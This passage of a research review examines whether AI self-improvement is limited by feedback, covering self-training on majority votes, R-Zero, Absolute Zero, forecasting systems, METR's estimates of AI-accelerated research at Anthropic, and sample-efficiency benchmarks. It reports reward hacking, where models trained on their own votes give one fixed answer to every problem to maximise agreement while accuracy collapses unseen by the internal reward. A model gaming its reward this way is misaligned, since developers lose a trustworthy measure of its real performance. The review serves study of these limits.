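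More votes make the result on B worse. With 15 votes, the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time, and with hundreds it wins almost always. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by too few votes from errors in the majority opinion itself. Its remedy deals only with the first kind, because the second generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which accepts an answer as correct only when agreement is strong and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers.

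### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used voting to train models on a test's questions without showing them the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for the rest. Voting repeats as training continues, so the labels can change.

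With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, though most of the other models in the main comparison gained a few points on these questions.

Some models passed the limit in the two-question example. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original vote. The example treats the questions as separate, but a method learned on one problem can help a model solve another, making its later votes better than its earlier ones.

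Wrong labels also do less harm than we might expect. On AIME, the vote at first picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, the vote picks 7, and most other attempts give various wrong numbers. Those attempts get a reward of 0, as they would with the right label. This protection weakens as the model's answers converge, because more of them match the wrong label.

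The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Before training, the model scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), so some of its failures probably had little to do with mathematics. With training, its answers to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600. As in the experiments by Song and colleagues, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

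### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with training on the true answers. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. With two of the training sets, voting did about as well as the true answers. With all three, voting at its best point in training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

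The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly difficult problems. At first, accuracy on the test problems rose as fast with voting as with the true answers. With voting, it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed as agreement among the model's answers jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

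The reward measures agreement, and a model can increase agreement either by solving more problems or by giving the same answer to every problem. The second strategy gets the maximum reward with accuracy close to zero. An agent in a learned simulator exploits the simulator's mistakes in a similar way, but here the model being trained also produces the faulty signal.

Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 alone did not cause a collapse. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so the training had no further effect. On a large set, new problems keep pushing the model towards more agreement among its own answers, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems a fixed answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

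They found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took all the labels from the original model's votes and never updated them. Training remained stable, and the results were about as good as with updated votes.
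- They trained only on the third of the problems where the votes agreed most. The model kept improving through three passes over the data and reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with the true answers.

Only the first of these needs outside answers during training, so a sealed system can avoid this kind of collapse for a while. However, fixed labels preserve the original vote's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) stabilises training in a related way, by separating the reward from the current model and comparing answers across different views of the data.

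Without an outside test, developers could mistake the collapse for success. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the internal reward looked best after the model had stopped doing mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 review, warns that several kinds of failure can stay hidden while the internal reward rises.

### R-Zero

The methods above still start from problems that people wrote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed those as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

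1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This equals 1 when half the answers agree and 0.2 when nine out of ten do, so the Challenger learns to write problems that the Solver answers inconsistently. The Solver then trains on the problems where three to seven answers agreed, using the most common answer as the label. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests after each round.

| Model size (parameters) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
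|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model peaked latest, which suggests that size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The researchers call this decline a collapse, but it was much milder than the one on DAPO, and all three models ended well above where they started.

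The labels got worse as training went on. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question-writer grew stronger. A Challenger that looks for problems where the Solver's answers differ also tends to find problems where a vote among those answers is unreliable.

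### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also had a model write its own tasks, but used the programming language Python to check the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training proceeds like this:

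1. The model proposes a task, such as a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If the program fails or gives different outputs on two runs, the system discards the task.
3. The model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns one for proposing the task, equal to 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if the attempts all succeed or all fail.

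The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-made problems, which used 57,000 of them. Larger versions gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest version levelled off, but the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

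Python's checks are external feedback, like a proof checker's, even though no person marked the answers. The model can influence only which programs Python runs. It could still choose tasks that teach it little, and Python cannot detect problems outside the answers it checks. A version based on Meta's Llama occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues considered a safety concern.

A more reliable checker does not guarantee a higher score, at least in a short run. The R-Zero paper compares R-Zero with Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and R-Zero scored about three points higher on mathematics tests. One likely reason is that R-Zero practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised coding. Absolute Zero's exact checker should give it an advantage later, when R-Zero's votes become unreliable, but neither paper compares the two methods over a long run.

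### Learning from real events

Votes and programs can mark an answer immediately, but a forecast can only be marked after the event. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that reads news from 125 websites each day and writes questions about events due the next day. One part of the system searches for evidence and another turns it into a forecast. After the event, an AI agent looks up the outcome on the web and scores the forecast. The system also saves the evidence it found before the event, so that in later training the model has to forecast the outcome instead of looking it up.

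EvoForesight ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a public forecasting leaderboard. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model for two rounds on its more successful forecasts. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better) fell from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630.

In another experiment, the model's parameters stayed the same and the system wrote down lessons from its past forecasts for later use:

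| Past forecasts used | Brier score | Average error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 2.80% |
| 88 | 0.128 | 2.40% |
| 186 | 0.123 | 2.32% |
| 262 | 0.122 | 2.28% |

The researchers describe the gains as compounding, but each round in these experiments added less than the one before. They attribute the slowdown in the second experiment to later lessons covering subjects the test rarely includes. The improvement may also not come from the real outcomes, because the system hides them from the judge that scores its search for evidence. The system does use them to train the forecasting model and to find weaknesses.

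When EvoForesight wrote harder questions aimed at those weaknesses, accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, as intended. Training on such questions improved the forecasts slightly more than ordinary training did. In R-Zero, harder questions came with worse labels, but a forecasting question can be hard to answer in advance and still have a clear outcome the next day. The system has to wait for that outcome, however fast its computer is.

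### Schaul's conditions

In a 2024 position paper, Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argued that a sealed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and aligned with the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power.

Differences in feedback explain most of the results above. A majority vote is a good guide to correct answers at first, but becomes a worse one as the model learns to agree with itself. Running programs in Python remains a reliable way to check predictions of what they do. Coverage also matters. Removing R-Zero's penalty for repetitive problems lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8, and the loss of rare correct answers in Song and colleagues' experiments is also a failure of coverage. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models peaked later in R-Zero and gained more in Absolute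 Zero, but the generation-verification gap closed about equally fast at every size tested.

The conditions are hard to refute because "broad enough" has no fixed threshold, so almost any failure could be attributed to a lack of coverage. A system that kept improving under clearly misaligned feedback would be evidence against them, but none of these systems did.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review that current self-improvement consistently levels off. Some newer systems have kept improving for as long as their developers ran them, but they had outside help. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) started with true answers to a small set of easy problems, and the labels its model produced became more accurate over three rounds while the problems became harder. With answers to 10% of the data, it outperformed standard training with answers to all of it. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues,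 2026) describes a system that writes its own notes on how to do legal work. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 30% to 55% without help from a human expert or a stronger model, but it received feedback on its training tasks.

*MM-Zero* (2026) comes closest to showing sustained improvement without an outside signal. It trained models to reason about images without any external data. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy reached 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. But five rounds is a short run, given that R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three before it declined. Training without external data can also include external feedback, as in Absolute Zero, so this result does not establish that a model can keep improving on its own judgement alone.

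## AI systems doing AI research

The drift essay is mainly concerned with AI systems that build better AI systems. People still direct this work, but by 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it. One cycle of AI research goes roughly like this:

1. A person or an AI system has an idea, such as a change to the training data or to the design of the network.
2. A programmer or an AI system writes the code. Tests and error messages soon show whether it runs.
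3. Small training runs test the idea. A common measure is the new model's error on text that was not in its training data.
4. The ideas that worked go into a full-size training run. By outside estimates the largest runs usually take three to four months, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.
5. The developers evaluate the new model with automatic tests, human graders and reports from users.
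6. The new model helps with the next cycle.

External feedback enters in steps 2 to 5, and most of it comes from computation. A training run is an experiment on a neural network, and a bad idea gives a bad result even if the researcher was confident in it. Experiments in a data centre can therefore correct an AI researcher's mistakes without a laboratory, much as the rules of chess corrected AlphaZero's. But these experiments can take far more computing time than games of chess. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, while one large training run occupies a huge number of chips for months.

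AI research also has no rule that settles which model is better. Error on unseen text is easy to measure, but Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, describes a long-standing gap between how accurate models measure and how productive they make their users. Closing that gap requires people, so a system confined to a data centre would lack part of step 5. Reed's "Goodhart Singularity" is a prediction of what would happen to such a system.

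Companies disagree about when to call this cycle recursive self-improvement. Some count any contribution by AI to a better model, while others mean AI that does all the work without people, according to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that the first kind has gone on for years, because programmers use each generation of models to write code for the next.

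### Feedback in robotics

The same cycle is much more expensive for a robot. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, compare the conditions for self-improvement in software and in the physical world:

| | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | Tests, scores or a model's judgement | Sensors, people or learned detectors |
| Cost of trying a change | Computing | Computing, robot time, supervision and wear |
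| Undoing a mistake | Restoring an earlier version often works | Restoring the software does not repair damage |
| Starting again | Often just a new process | Someone may have to put the objects back |
| What changes meanwhile | Tasks, tools and test sets | The same, plus objects, calibration and hardware |

The main example is a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. If an automatic check records a bad grasp as a success because its sensors did not detect the failure, the robot learns the faulty movement and repeats it on real hardware. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts, so a robot's model of its own body can become wrong even though the model's parameters stay the same.

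The number of trials is the most obvious limit. One robot that attempted a grasp every 30 seconds, day and night, would need about 42 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games of chess in nine hours. A thousand robots could do it in about 15 days, but somebody would have to buy, supervise and repair them. Practice in simulation is cheaper, but the robot may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

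Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots improved their behaviour, made later learning easier or revised their own learning procedures, but they could not isolate a gain from recursion in any of the physical studies. Showing such a gain would take at least two rounds of revision. The system would have to use what it learned from its first repairs to make the next revision better, and the improved system would then have to help improve itself again. Luo and colleagues also cite work in which extra data from robots' own practice often brought modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed.

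### Can intelligence replace experiments?

In 2008, the writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued that even a superhuman mind could not cure ageing just by thinking about it, because it would have to run experiments on living cells and people, and those can't run faster than the biological processes they study.

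François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected on broader grounds in a 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion. Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular surroundings and that most of what people can do comes from their tools, culture and circumstances, so a better brain alone would not get far. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet Chollet judged its progress to be roughly linear, even though the number of researchers and their spending grew exponentially.

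Yudkowsky took the opposite side in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, a civilisation of very intelligent people receives small amounts of data, years apart, from a world outside their own. They study every bit and eventually work out how that world works. Yudkowsky also claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

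Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, so even the cleverest observer couldn't tell from a webcam which is right. A strong mind may need very little evidence to think of a good theory, but to choose between theories that predict the same pictures, it needs a different observation, such as the bending of starlight near the sun. Kelly and Yudkowsky can therefore both be largely right, since Kelly is writing about how long an experiment takes and Yudkowsky about how much a mind can learn from it. Kelly's examples also fit biology better than AI research, where faster chips and more efficient programs shorten the experiments.

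Lambert's position lies between these. Lambert argues that an intelligence explosion requires models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and nothing to make the process less efficient as it runs. Lambert accepts that AI will be central to building AI but expects friction to break these assumptions, resulting in "lossy self-improvement". In hindsight, Lambert expects, progress will look closer to linear than to exponential.

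One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. Another is that adding agents adds repetition. Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. None of this friction depends on drift, so it would remain even if feedback were plentiful.

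*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is closer to the drift essay. Salvaggio compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that many copies of one model lack the variety that improvement needs. The collapse of models trained on their own majority votes supports this argument. It is a weaker objection to the research cycle above, which is not sealed because its training runs keep returning results that the models did not choose.

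### When a need for feedback becomes a limit

Suppose thinking and coding take 70% of a research cycle and waiting for experiments takes 30%. If AI makes the thinking and coding s times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole cycle becomes

1/(0.3 + 0.7/s)

times as fast. Thinking twice as fast gives a speed-up of 1.5, ten times as fast gives 2.7, and a hundred times gives 3.26. No speed of thought gets past 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law.

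This limits the speed of research, but a laboratory working 3.3 times as fast as before can still keep improving its models as long as there is something left to improve. If better judgement halves the number of experiments per cycle, waiting falls to 15% of the original cycle time and the maximum speedup rises to 6.7 times.

How the need for feedback changes from one generation to the next therefore matters more than whether feedback is needed at all. In every case in the table, the first generation needs 12 months of feedback and thinking takes no time.

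| Feedback time per generation | Total months after 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves (12, 6, 3 …) | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24 |
| Falls by a tenth (12, 10.8, 9.7 …) | 49 | 78 | 105 | 120 |
| Falls as 12/n (12, 6, 4, 3 …) | 27 | 35 | 43 | none |
| Stays at 12 | 60 | 120 | 240 | none |
| Grows by a tenth (12, 13.2, 14.5 …) | 73 | 191 | 687 | none |

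If the time per generation halves with each generation, any number of generations fits into 24 months, even though each one needs some feedback. Needing some feedback therefore doesn't by itself put a ceiling on improvement. The essay predicts that the input per improvement will approach zero without reaching it, but this is true of each of the first three rows. In the third row, the total still grows without limit, so improvement never becomes explosive.

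The feedback time per generation cannot keep halving forever. If each generation needs at least one month of feedback, the times become 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 months and so on. Twenty generations then take 38.5 months, and from the fifth onwards the one-month minimum limits the pace to one generation a month, which is still 12 times the starting pace.

The table counts generations but doesn't show how much each one improves the system. If each generation's gain is half the previous one's, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. That ceiling would remain even if feedback were instant and required no resources, because it would come from diminishing returns of the kind Allen described and Yudkowsky's k measures. The drift argument gives no reason to expect such diminishing returns.

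### Computing power for experiments

How long AI researchers wait for results depends largely on how many chips they can use. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace. People disagree about how much that limit would slow progress.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that thinking and experiments can't easily replace each other, so a large number of automated researchers would soon run short of chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has been more optimistic. It argues that automated researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop failures early, and that more efficient training methods would let the same chips run more experiments. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so experiments may have to grow along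 with the models.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. When they measured computing power in the simplest way, labour seemed able to replace much of it, but when they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, it could replace hardly any. The historical record therefore supports either conclusion, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest models to count.

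Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Both inputs are measured as multiples of their earlier levels. With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Unlike in the 30% example, the rate of progress has no maximum, because extra thinking can partly replace missing experiments. But doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times the labour.

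Kwa also found some evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which extra code is useless unless the rest of researchers' work grows in proportion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could double the rest of their work by spending all their time on it, so under this bottleneck they would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code.

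An eightfold increase doesn't fit that picture unless much of the code is padding or barely useful. AI does tend to write longer programs for the same purpose. Correcting for this with a rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment lowers the increase to about 4.4, still well above 2. However, the calculation compares coding with researchers' other work and does not show that coding can replace training runs.

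The supply of experiments also grows with computing power, which Kwa estimates triples each year. In Greenblatt's formula, that tripling raises progress by a factor of about 1.6 even if labour stays the same.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an 11-week study that METR conducted at Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

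Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

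Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but this interpretation no longer holds when unreleased models are included.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

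That last finding bears most directly on the drift argument, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but readers still have to rely on its judgement.

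Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, separate from the chips that train the final models. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for such an expansion in computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. He infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published the figures that would confirm it.

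Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though they agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has passed the threshold for doubled progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

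### What a twofold speed-up implies

Cotra then works backwards from the twofold figure to how much faster the researchers themselves must be:

1. Better models come from better methods and from larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better methods come from labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
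3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x, which agrees well with this. But such reports can be badly wrong. Kwa recalls an earlier METR study in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

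If the estimate is right, researchers who work ten times as fast are making progress only twice as fast, because faster thinking does not speed up the experiments and training runs that AI research also needs.

The same numbers are consistent with different forecasts. Suppose labour has become ten times as fast and progress has doubled. A strict bottleneck can explain this if 44% of the original cycle was spent waiting. Another tenfold increase in the speed of labour would then raise progress only from 2 to about 2.2 times the original rate. A formula of Greenblatt's type, with its exponent adjusted to fit, matches the current figures equally well but predicts a rise to 4 times. Researchers could distinguish between the two with data from the next year or two, provided that companies also publish how much computing power their experiments use.

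### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure directly the share of its research that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three public measures, along with the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

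In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

Under the speed-limit formula, research would go 1.35 times as fast if that 26% of the working time shrank to nothing and everything else took as long as before. Doubling the speed would therefore also require large savings in the work that people still lead. The ratings come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure, which is a weakness, although it is easier to check from records who did a piece of work than to judge how good it was.

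### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is its average prediction error, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published the loss of its models over several years. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues there that the measure could help companies agree on safety standards.

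*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to these figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

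AI may not have caused the steep fall. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated human research with newly available computing power. On that account, the fall came from delayed improvements arriving together, and it should slow down again. The graph cannot distinguish this from an acceleration caused by AI, because it shows how good the models became, not who found the improvements.

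Loss also doesn't measure an important part of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and trains a model using feedback on its answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, meaning they predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

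### Choosing experiments and learning from them

A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments. In an internal test by Anthropic, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

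Whole research projects are harder for AI systems. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the research. They did not adjust to feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed.

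Hong's November test at Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in newer systems, none of which met the group's standard for employees. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference chooses poorly between versions, so it would waste some of the good results from its experiments.

The drift essay assumes that a system will use feedback once it arrives. These agents had results but often failed to learn from them, so both poor judgement and the wait for experiments currently hold back automated research. Training can improve judgement, which would reduce the number of runs each advance takes. The feedback time per generation will shrink if judgement keeps improving faster than the remaining discoveries get harder, as in the upper rows of the table, and grow if the discoveries get harder faster.

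## Measuring how much feedback an improvement costs

*Recursive Superintelligence (Singularity) is Constrained by Drift* proposes ranking intelligences by how much input from the environment each one needs per "intelligence update". It expects more intelligent agents to need less on most tasks, though never zero. A measure like this would be useful, because the speed of self-improvement depends heavily on whether each generation of AI needs less feedback than the last. But the essay leaves four things undefined:

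- The unit of input could be a bit, an action, an hour or an experiment.
- The unit of improvement could be a percentage point on a test, but going from 50% to 51% may take far less feedback than going from 98% to 99%.
- The essay mentions mathematics, maze solving and language as tasks, but doesn't explain how to combine them. An agent might learn mazes quickly and languages slowly.
- Earlier training may or may not count as input.

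Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, shows how much it matters whether earlier data counts as feedback. It became more successful by practicing inside its world model, with no new data from the game. If only new input counts, this improvement required no feedback, which is impossible according to the essay. It required a great deal if we also count the recorded human play that the agent had learned from.

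### Counting interactions

The simplest measure, called sample efficiency, is how many times a learner interacts with its environment before it reaches a set score. Researchers can also fix the number of interactions and compare the scores. In the Atari 100k test, for example, a learner gets 100,000 actions in each Atari video game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play.

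Older methods often used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) lists results for Pong, a simple table-tennis game with a maximum score of 21. Rainbow, which learns without a world model, scored 20.9 after 200 million frames. EfficientZero, which learns a world model and plans with it, scored 20.1 after 400,000 frames, a 500th as many.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, measures efficiency directly. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's efficiency on that level is

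(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighted twice as heavily as level 1 and level 3 three times as heavily. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed.

Suppose people take 20, 40 and 60 actions on the three levels of a game, and an AI takes 20, 80 and 50. Its efficiencies are 1, 0.25 and 1.15 (the last would be 1.44 without the maximum). The score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15)/6, or 82.5%.

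Leading AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one designed for OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the second set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in a set-up of that kind (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

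Smaller systems have also improved. The best entry in the year's competition, which required systems to run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of running time. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and nobody trained the model's parameters on the test games.

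The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ mainly because of memory. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. A system that doesn't retain what an action revealed may have to repeat the action, so feedback efficiency depends on the whole system and not just the model.

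More reasoning can partly make up for poor memory. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum, while the cost of the test fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. More reasoning didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, higher than with low effort. When the set-up preserved its reasoning, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

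An action count also combines the actions spent learning a level with those needed to complete it. Suppose the shortest route through a level takes 40 actions. Even an agent that started with a perfect model of the level would need all 40. If a person finishes in 100 actions and an AI in 50, the AI used half as many actions in total but only a sixth as many beyond the minimum (10 compared with 60). The games are also much simpler than most real problems, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and the goal never changes. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

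### Two systems that economise on feedback

Memento 3, the system that Zhao and colleagues developed, treats actions in the real game as a limited budget. It uses a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and stores what it learns in a written rulebook:

1. The agent takes an action and records what happens.
2. If the result contradicts the rulebook, the language model revises the rules.
3. It turns the rules into a program that predicts the next screen.
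4. The program replays every recorded action and has to reproduce every cell of every screen.
5. A planner searches the program for a route to the goal. The agent follows the route and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

Only actions in the real game use up the budget, so the planner can simulate as many routes as computing power allows. Stopping at the first wrong prediction also keeps an error from affecting the rest of the plan.

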